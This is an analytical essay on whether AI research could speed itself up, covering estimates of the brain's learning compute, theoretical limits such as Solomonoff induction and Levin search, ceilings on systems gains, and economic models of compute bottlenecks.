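In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

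Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in the same month, estimating the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

Both measures track how much work the companies give to AI systems, not how much that work reduces the compute a training run needs. An agent could lead a quarter of the work by running evaluations and fixing code without improving the learning algorithm.

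### Small gains and scale

Tuning and recombining existing methods can produce large gains. METR's classification suggests that most of the speedrun's 31-fold speedup came from the kinds of ideas that agents can already implement. An automated researcher that tried every published method on a company's own training recipe might find useful gains that nobody has had time to look for.

But the largest historical gains, from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, depended on scale, and small contests are a poor place to find such methods. By the rule of six, the January 2025 speedrun record used only about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Chinchilla scaling saves almost nothing at that size, so an agent that kept only the changes that helped in the speedrun would have had no reason to keep it. A small contest can still produce a method that works in large models, as happened with Muon, but Muon was invented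 by people, not by an AI system.

AI companies may be further ahead than the public experiments suggest. They have more compute, can use models before release, and have good reason to keep secret any better learning algorithm they find. The record holder who described the speedrun's late gains had studied language models for only six months, as a hobby, and expects research at the leading laboratories to be substantially more advanced.

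There are some hints of such work. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models doesn't mention this contribution. Help that saves researchers time also may not save FLOP. To show that an AI system had found a method with a scale-dependent gain, a company would have to publish the method's CEG at several training sizes.

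## How efficient could a learner be?

The modest gains AI agents have found so far don't show how much more improvement is possible. Researchers have looked for the limit in the human brain, which learns language from far fewer words than any leading language model, and in mathematical theories of ideal learners.

### Saving computation and saving data

A learner can be efficient with computation or with data, and improving one kind of efficiency can worsen the other. The CEG measures only computation. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a training run sized by the Chinchilla rule matches a 10^23-FLOP run sized by Kaplan's rule with about a seventh of the compute but roughly five times as much text.

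A developer with plenty of chips and little text would want the opposite trade, and that situation may become common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%.

### The brain's computing budget

To use the brain as a benchmark for compute, we need to express its activity in FLOP. The usual figure comes from Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), an investigation for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software.

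Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals passing between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks that various models of learning would fit within the same range. His other methods give a wider range.

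| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Count signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up from image-recognition networks, compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Scale up from a simple model of the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scale up from neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Most 8-bit arithmetic an ideal conventional computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | 10^21 |

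Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning comes to

**10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP**

The total could be from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, given the range from counting signals. Reflection's Beam model has already used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the central figure.

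The estimate is of an amount that would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares it to a count of the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses this benchmark to estimate that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. Forethought labels the piece a rough note.

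The first part of the estimate compares AI training with a human lifetime of learning, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought wrote before GPT-6 existed and assumed that its training compute would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's had exceeded GPT-2's, which gave 10^29 FLOP. If each of those FLOP were as useful as one in a human brain, GPT-6's training would be 10^29 / 10^24 = 10^5 times less efficient than a person's, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude.

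The second part covers improvements beyond the brain. Davidson and Houlden list them in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*:

| Source of the gain | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
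| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Direct exchange of thoughts between copies, instead of speech | 3 to 10 |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to 9 × 10^13, or about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding 5 orders of magnitude gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

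The largest item on the list is also the weakest. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain as a network with 10^14 parameters that sees one data point per second, or 10^9 in 30 years. The Chinchilla rule is 20 data points per parameter, so by that rule the brain is far too large for its data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, such a network would have the same loss as one with about 330 million parameters trained on 6.6 billion tokens, which would need about 46,000 times less compute. But a language model of that size can't match a person, so the law doesn't seem to apply to brains. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may scale differently. Without this item, their other factors multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

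### Replacing the assumed training run

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times 10^24, which makes the first part of the total 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5. With the same 4 to 10 orders beyond the brain, the total falls to between 6.7 and 12.7, with a midpoint of 9.7.

Grok 4's figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI based it largely on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. The two numbers imply an average of 57% of the chips' 16-bit peak, slightly more than ByteDance's MegaScale achieved. Either xAI did some of the arithmetic at 8 bits or the FLOP figure is too high. At 40% MFU, the same hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and a gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude. Vladimir Nesov guesses in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that a leading model of 2026 took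 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would widen the gap to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

These differences are small next to the uncertainty about the brain. If a human lifetime takes 10^22 FLOP, Grok 4's training was 4.7 orders of magnitude less efficient, but if it takes 10^26, the gap is only 0.7 orders. The comparison also assumes that Grok 4 is as capable as a human expert. If it is less capable, the true gap is larger, because a model that matched the expert would need a longer training run.

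Forethought's first figure is therefore partly a forecast of how much compute human-level AI will need with current methods. Davidson and Houlden assumed a run of 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^29, which gives 4 orders of magnitude, and they allow for 2 to 6.

The 12 orders are Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how much more a fixed amount of compute could achieve, which doesn't imply that today's abilities could be reached with a trillionth of the compute. They think the possible compute savings for a fixed ability could be much smaller, since nobody could train a general AI system with the compute that GPT-4 uses for one forward pass. They point out that even on their reading, the gains would be much bigger than any on record. The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain in language models is only 4.3 orders, and it is an extrapolation.

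### Words heard and tokens read

The brain's lead over AI systems is much clearer in data than in compute. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by age 13, as Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token.

| | Child up to age 13 | DeepSeek-V3 |
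|---|---|---|
| Words | At most 100 million | 11 trillion |
| Total FLOP | 4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| FLOP per word | 4 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^11 |

The child's FLOP figure is based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, and the model's is based on the rule of six. The child needs about 110,000 times fewer words than the model but only 8 times fewer FLOP, and that factor of 8 is well within the uncertainty about the brain. The brain does about 14,000 times as much computation per word as the model, though much of it goes to seeing, moving and other activities.

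The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest, tests how well language models learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Participants train models on 10 million or 100 million words. In the first contest, more than half of the text came from speech, and about 40% was meant or suitable for children. The winning entries, which used an improved Transformer called LTG-BERT, outperformed Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar, language understanding and how models generalize, so the result doesn't show that a 100-million-word model knows as much as Llama 2. Many teams tried to imitate childhood more closely by giving the model easy text first, but this mostly didn't help.

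The first contest's rules let developers train models on the same text as many times as they liked. By 2024, the organizers had found that entries with more compute tended to score higher, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). They have since limited most models to ten passes through the text, partly because children don't hear the same input repeatedly. They still don't limit FLOP, so the contest measures data efficiency rather than compute efficiency. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to fill in hidden words, and the pattern of hidden words changed during training, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

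### Buying data efficiency with compute

Kim and colleagues measured how far extra compute can make up for limited data. They restricted training to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. The standard approach is to train a larger network on the same text repeatedly, but eventually the network starts to memorize the text and its loss on new text rises.

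They first prevented this with much stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual value for their largest networks. With that setting, the loss kept falling as networks grew:

**loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43**

N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard recipe.

Next, they trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Networks with different random seeds may learn different features of the text, so together they can predict better than one large network. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large networks gave a loss of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

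Part of this gain doesn't depend on extrapolation. Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each were 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe. If each trained on the text for 16 passes, twice the best number of passes for a single network, the five together took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP by the rule of six. A Chinchilla-proportioned run on the same text would take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth as much, but would end with a higher loss.

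Distillation can reduce the compute needed to run the final model. Kim and colleagues trained a single network with 300 million parameters on text from eight networks of the same size. The single network kept 83% of the improvement from using the eight together, but developers still have to train those eight first.

The gain was larger in a test on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of it came from better tuning. A smaller batch alone raised the score of a single 4-billion-token model from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token model used the original settings.

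A fivefold gain would close 0.7 of the roughly 5 orders of magnitude between DeepSeek-V3 and a child. The fitted curves suggest that the gain would persist with more text, but the experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens.

### Is the brain a fair comparison?

A child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and a fair count might include that search as part of the child's training. However, evolution could pass on its results only through the genome, which Davidson and Houlden say limits the brain's learning algorithm to about 10^9 bits. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 5,000 times as much, even at 8 bits each. A genome can hold a good learning rule, a plan of the brain and some instincts, but not a trained network of that size. AI researchers would have to find an equally good starting point, and that search could be very expensive, but they could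 then use the result in every later training run. Evolution's contribution is therefore better evidence that such a learner is hard to find than that it can't exist.

Children also learn from much more than words. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If every fibre carried just one bit per second, two eyes would deliver about 10^15 bits in 30 years of waking life, five times the size of DeepSeek-V3's training text. Warstadt and colleagues list input from several senses, interaction with other people and innate biases as possible reasons for children's efficiency. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't explain most of the gap in words. Rich sensory input is a bigger problem for Forethought's estimate, because if the brain receives 10^15 bits instead of 10^9 data points, it may not be short of data, and the factor of up to 100,000 could disappear.

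The two learners also acquire different skills. A language model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages, and facts from medicine, law and history, more than any person could learn in a lifetime. A person learns to walk, cook and read faces. Some of the extra text therefore goes toward the model's breadth, and a company that wanted a model only for expert AI research might need much less. BabyLM avoids part of this problem by testing only basic language skills, but that also means it can't show how much text a model needs to become an expert.

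An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but storing 10^14 synapses at two bytes each would fill the memory of 2,500 H100s. A synapse stores its own strength and acts on signals where they arrive, whereas a GPU has to fetch parameters from memory. Most neurons are also silent at any moment, and GPUs are bad at skipping scattered work. An algorithm copied from the brain might therefore need few FLOP and still run slowly because of low MFU. However, a GPU can apply the same parameters in many places at once and use an error at the output to adjust every layer, which the brain apparently can't do. A good algorithm for GPUs may therefore be very different from the brain's.

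### Solomonoff induction

Mathematicians have also studied learners with no physical limits at all. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a method for predicting any sequence of bits, such as a text in digital form. Imagine a computer that can run every possible program and takes its program from a series of coin flips. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries and a 20-bit program once in a million, so the simplest explanations of x count most. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is

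**M(x followed by 1) / M(x)**

Suppose the data really come from some random process that a computer could simulate, and that the shortest program for this process has K bits. The coin flips produce that program with probability 2^(−K). M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−K) times the true probability of x, apart from a constant that depends on the choice of computer. Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on prediction error:

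**extra loss, added up over all predictions ≤ K bits**

The extra loss is how much worse the method does than a predictor that knew the true process from the start. Solomonoff also proved that the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 × K on average, however long the sequence. For a process with K = 1,000, the total is at most about 347, so the predicted probability can be wrong by more than 0.1 only about 35,000 times on average.

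This sets an upper limit on the data an ideal learner needs, which depends on how complex the source is. If a billion bits were enough to describe how people produce text, the average extra loss would be at most 0.0001 bits per word after the 11 trillion words DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. After a child's 100 million words, the limit would be 10 bits per word, which is too high to guarantee much. The real number of bits is unknown, and it could be far more than a billion because text contains so many facts about the world.

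No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually output x. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M(x) will rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell in general how close it is.

The bound on data gives no information about compute. Encryption software uses short programs that turn a secret 256-bit key into an endless stream of random-looking bits. The program and key together might take a few thousand bits, so Solomonoff's method would soon predict the stream almost perfectly. As far as anyone knows, no practical predictor would do better than guessing, because finding the key would mean trying a large share of about 10^77 possible keys.

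### Levin search

In 1973, Leonid Levin found a way to take running time into account. His method applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of L bits a share of 2^(−L) of the computer's time. If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the whole search takes about

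**2^L × t steps**

The factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so for very large problems Levin search is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. Unlike Solomonoff's method, it can run on a real computer. A learner could use it to look for a short, fast program that reproduces its data.

The constant makes it useless for all but the shortest programs. If Beam's 6,144 GPUs could carry out one step of the search per FLOP at peak throughput, they would take about 80 seconds to find a 50-bit program that runs for a million steps. Finding a 100-bit program with the same running time would take about 3 billion years, and hardly any useful learning algorithm fits into 100 bits.

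Levin's result shows that a general method can come within a constant factor of the fastest solution, but not how fast that solution is. We therefore can't use it to work out how far AdamW or the Transformer is from the best possible learner.

### The loss that no learner can remove

Scaling laws contain a limit of a different kind, the constant E, which is the loss that remains however large the network and its training text become. If the formula holds, E is the entropy of text, the uncertainty left after the best possible prediction. It can't be zero, because text contains choices that nothing earlier in the passage determines, such as the name of a new character. Similarly, the best prediction for a fair coin is 50% for each side, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every toss, and more training can't reduce it.

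Kim and colleagues fitted curves of loss against the amount of data for their standard recipe, single networks with higher weight decay, and ensembles. The curves level off at nearly the same loss, between 1.89 and 1.96, even though the recipes differ up to fivefold in the data they need. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to choosing among about 6.7 equally likely tokens. E therefore limits how good predictions can get, but not how much data or compute it takes to get close to that limit.

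The fitted E may also be higher than the true entropy, because it is extrapolated from the results of one family of learners. The encryption example shows how large the difference can be. Once a predictor has seen enough of the stream to determine the key, the true uncertainty about each later bit is close to zero. Every practical learner would still level off at a loss of one bit per bit, and a researcher fitting a scaling law would mistake that for the floor.

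### When the data suffice but the computation doesn't

Computer scientists have found ordinary-looking learning problems with the same gap between what data can reveal and what a computer can work out. In one of the simplest, known as parity, each example is a list of 1,000 random bits, with a label that shows whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of positions is odd or even. The learner has to find the subset.

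About 1,000 examples are enough to identify the subset. A computer can then solve the examples as a system of equations in about a billion steps, using the elimination method taught in school. A neural network trained in the usual way can fail completely on the same problem if the subset is large. A guess with one wrong position predicts no better than a coin toss, so the measured error is almost no help in deciding how to adjust the network. For this problem, a better learning algorithm enormously reduces the compute needed.

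Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. About 2,000 examples still contain enough information to identify the subset, but elimination no longer works because each step combines the errors. Trying every subset would take 2^1000 attempts. The best known methods are faster, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of positions. Cryptographers are confident enough that the problem is hard to base encryption schemes on it.

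In other problems, more data can reduce the computation needed. Suppose a scientist measures 10,000 quantities in each sample, and 100 of them vary together slightly while the rest are noise. Ignoring constant factors, about 900 samples contain enough information to identify the 100, but the known fast methods need about 10,000. In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed that, in a closely related version of the problem, a fast method that needed far fewer samples would also give a fast solution to a graph problem for which decades of work have found none. A learner with 1,000 samples may therefore face an infeasible calculation despite having enough data, while one with 10,000 can finish quickly.

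This suggests that language models may use so much text partly because some of it replaces computation that would otherwise be infeasible. Nobody has shown that learning language is hard in this way, and children show that 100 million words can be enough for a learner that starts with a human brain and senses. For expert skills such as mathematical research, the most efficient combination of data and compute could be very different.

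### Limits on data, compute or neither

| Evidence or result | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard in childhood | About 100 million words can be enough for fluent speech | No limit |
| Brain's lifetime computation | No limit | About 10^24 FLOP can be enough, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right |
| Solomonoff induction | An ideal learner's total extra loss is at most K bits | No limit, since no computer can run it |
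| Levin search | No limit | Within a constant factor of the fastest program, but the factor is astronomical |
| Irreducible loss | No limit | No limit |
| Noisy parity and similar problems | Few examples contain the answer | Finding it seems infeasible, sometimes unless more data are available |

The human brain is the only source of a usable estimate of the FLOP that a broadly capable learner needs. It shows how much can be enough, but doesn't establish the minimum. If learning efficiency improved by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude over the largest known training run, AI training would still be no more efficient than the central estimate for a human lifetime. The case for gains beyond that point rests on guesses like those of Davidson and Houlden.

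## How do the two ceilings affect AI research that speeds itself up?

When AI systems do much of the research on AI, each software improvement can help produce the next. A company that makes its experiments run twice as fast, or halves the arithmetic they need, can do twice as many on the same chips. Its automated researchers also run on those chips, so better software lets it run more of them, and their discoveries improve the software again.

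*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in chips or human staff. Whether this happens depends largely on the return on research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Easy ideas run out, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1, because the extra experiments and researchers that greater efficiency makes possible more than make up for this, and slows down if the return is below 1.

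### A combined bound on systems gains

On a fixed set of chips, engineers can speed up training by raising MFU or lowering precision. Multiplying what remains of each gives a rough upper bound:

**largest systems gain = (1 / MFU) × (peak at lowest precision / peak at current precision)**

The table applies it to three real training runs and one hypothetical run, taking the lowest precision that each chip speeds up.

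| Run | From MFU | From precision | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (41% at 16 bits, H100) | 2.4× | 2× | 5× |
| DeepSeek-V3 (about 20% of the 8-bit peak, H800) | 5× | 1× | 5× |
| Hypothetical run (50% at 16 bits, B200) | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| Beam (21% at 16 bits, GB300) | 4.8× | 6× | 29× |

These bounds are generous because they assume that MFU can reach 100%, that every operation can run at the lowest precision, and that the network learns just as much at that precision. If 4-bit training had a CEG of 0.8, the hypothetical run's bound of 8 would fall to 6.4. If engineers could raise its MFU only to the 55% that MegaScale reached, and 4-bit arithmetic saved no more time than it did for Dory1.0-4B, the gain would be about 1.3.

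In the other direction, chips with fast 1-bit arithmetic might add a factor of 4, but the company would have to buy them. Using idle research GPUs would also allow more experiments, but it wouldn't make any single run faster.

### How long the headroom lasts

Suppose software efficiency doubles every four months, which is an eightfold gain per year and slightly slower than Anson Ho's guess of tenfold. If all of this came from systems gains, a company with 8× headroom would use it up in three doublings, or 12 months. A 100,000-fold gain would take 16.6 doublings, or about 5.5 years, and is much smaller than the trillionfold improvement that Forethought thinks possible.

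The pace would probably change over time. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/return − 1) times as long as the one before. With a return of 0.8, for example, each doubling needs 2.4 times as much research as the last, but the company can do only twice as much research per month, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. Every case in the table starts with a doubling time of four months.

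| Return on research | Time to gain 8× | Time to gain 100,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 5.5 years |
| 1.25 | 11 months | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 9 months | 1.1 years |

The return on research hardly matters for systems gains, because they reach their ceiling in about a year whatever the return is. But a modest difference in the return determines whether learning efficiency takes a few years or a few decades to reach its ceiling.

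The times for 8× are also too short, because the last improvements before a ceiling are usually the hardest. Cunningham and colleagues expect low ceilings like this one to cause "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until little remains to improve. The company keeps the higher speed, but further growth has to come from other parts of the work.

### When compute limits research

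The calculation above assumes that research effort grows as fast as software efficiency. It might not, because researchers need to run experiments, and a million automated researchers with one GPU between them would spend most of their time waiting. Economists often describe such bottlenecks with this formula:

**Y = (a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r)^(1/r)**

Here Y is the speed of software progress, L is human and automated research labour, and K is the compute available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight a sets the relative importance of labour, and r describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When r is negative, a shortage of one limits how much the other can speed up progress.

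With a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and K = 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving 0.5^(−5) = 32. Progress therefore cannot exceed 32 times today's rate. An eightfold systems gain raises K to 8 and the limit to 256 times today's rate.

| Research labour | Speed with K = 1 | Speed with K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 51 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 126 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 256 |

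The systems gain multiplies the speed of progress by 2.5 at today's level of labour, by about 5 with 1,000 times the labour, and by the full 8 with unlimited labour. Kernel engineering therefore becomes more valuable as the number of automated researchers grows, but it can raise the limit only once. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort can no longer grow, so progress eventually slows.

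### The case against a bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an argument by Epoch AI that used an estimate equivalent to r = −0.4, taken from American manufacturing. With a = 0.5, that value limits progress to about six times today's speed. Other economic estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits between roughly 2 and 100 times today's speed.

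Forethought doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.

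Bottlenecks also tend to weaken as companies reorganize around whatever they have most of. A factory may take years to reorganize, but Forethought thinks fast automated researchers might take only days or weeks. They could stop bad experiments early, design better ones, or concentrate on improvements that need little compute.

The most important objection for the two ceilings is about what K measures. If K is the number of FLOP available for experiments, only systems gains can raise it on fixed chips, and those gains soon run out. Forethought argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the number of FLOP. When learning efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability, so K measured this way keeps growing with no known limit.

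One objection is that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't provide more of those. Ho cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and describes many ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale. Forethought points out, however, that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. This is a good point, but it is weaker if much of the measured progress came from running a few older ideas at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

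Forethought thinks r is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%. Such an increase would require a doubling every 22 days. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives a software gain of that size in a year a chance of about 15%, which is within Forethought's range.

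### Evidence from company spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well compute and employees substitute for each other. They collected estimates of wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are good substitutes.

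The answer depended on the definition of compute. For raw compute, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with 2.6% more compute per employee, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and means there is no limit. For the number of near-frontier experiments, the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would add nothing.

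The data aren't enough to determine which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute, and they warn that this could badly distort the second result. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

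### Is the return on research above 1?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets aside compute for experiments and training and asks whether AI labour could grow fast enough. He finds that the efficiency of running AI researchers has to improve quickly, or there won't be enough of them. He also finds that AI systems have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly, or those tasks will delay the rest of the work.

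He estimates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research staff. Measured in logarithms, efficiency grew by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and staff by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), so the return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding number for the takeover of human tasks is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew each input from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion.

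Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

He estimates efficiency growth mainly from the falling price of running openly available models, after subtracting hardware improvements. Prices also fall when engineers write better kernels or keep GPUs busier, so part of the 0.92 may be systems gains that can't continue for long. The return is only 1.07, so losing a tenth of that growth would bring it below the threshold of 1.

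### Progress on a fixed amount of compute

The historical record of efficiency gains is harder to use because the gains depend on training scale. According to Forethought's notes, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 if training compute grows as it actually did. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

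That difference changes the outlook for the feedback loop. Dividing each growth rate by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff gives a return of about 1.4 with growing compute and 0.7 with fixed compute. The calculation is crude because staff numbers may have grown at a different rate before 2022, but it shows how crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs can distort a forecast.

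On this reading, past progress overstates what automated researchers could achieve on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately extreme formula:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't help until T grows. If the chips are fixed, T can grow only through systems gains, so in this model the low ceiling on hardware use also limits the benefit of better learning methods.

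Scale dependence also supports a more optimistic reading. If methods become useful only above a certain amount of compute, then each increase in compute makes a new set of methods useful, and researchers have had little time to explore the newest set. The 155-fold gain is what was available at 10^18 FLOP. Today's largest runs use several hundred million times as much compute, and there may be far more to find at that scale. Forethought adds that larger gains are easier to notice, so finding the methods that produce them may take less skill.

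Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why past progress may be a poor guide. Companies were building larger clusters, so they looked for methods that suited large runs. Researchers with fixed compute would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how much a leading company could gain this way. Ho thinks large gains at constant compute are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before he studied scale dependence. Better training data might avoid part of the problem, though its benefits may depend on scale too.

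### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strongly AI research currently speeds itself up, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By their calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the effect of each point is growing.

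The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return on research of 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly. More AI labour may therefore add little once a problem's easier improvements have been found.

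Anthropic's system cards provide more direct evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In the card for Opus 5.5, released in September, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If METR counted the FLOP that the chips actually performed, this also means that higher MFU in the main training runs didn't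 cause the acceleration. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

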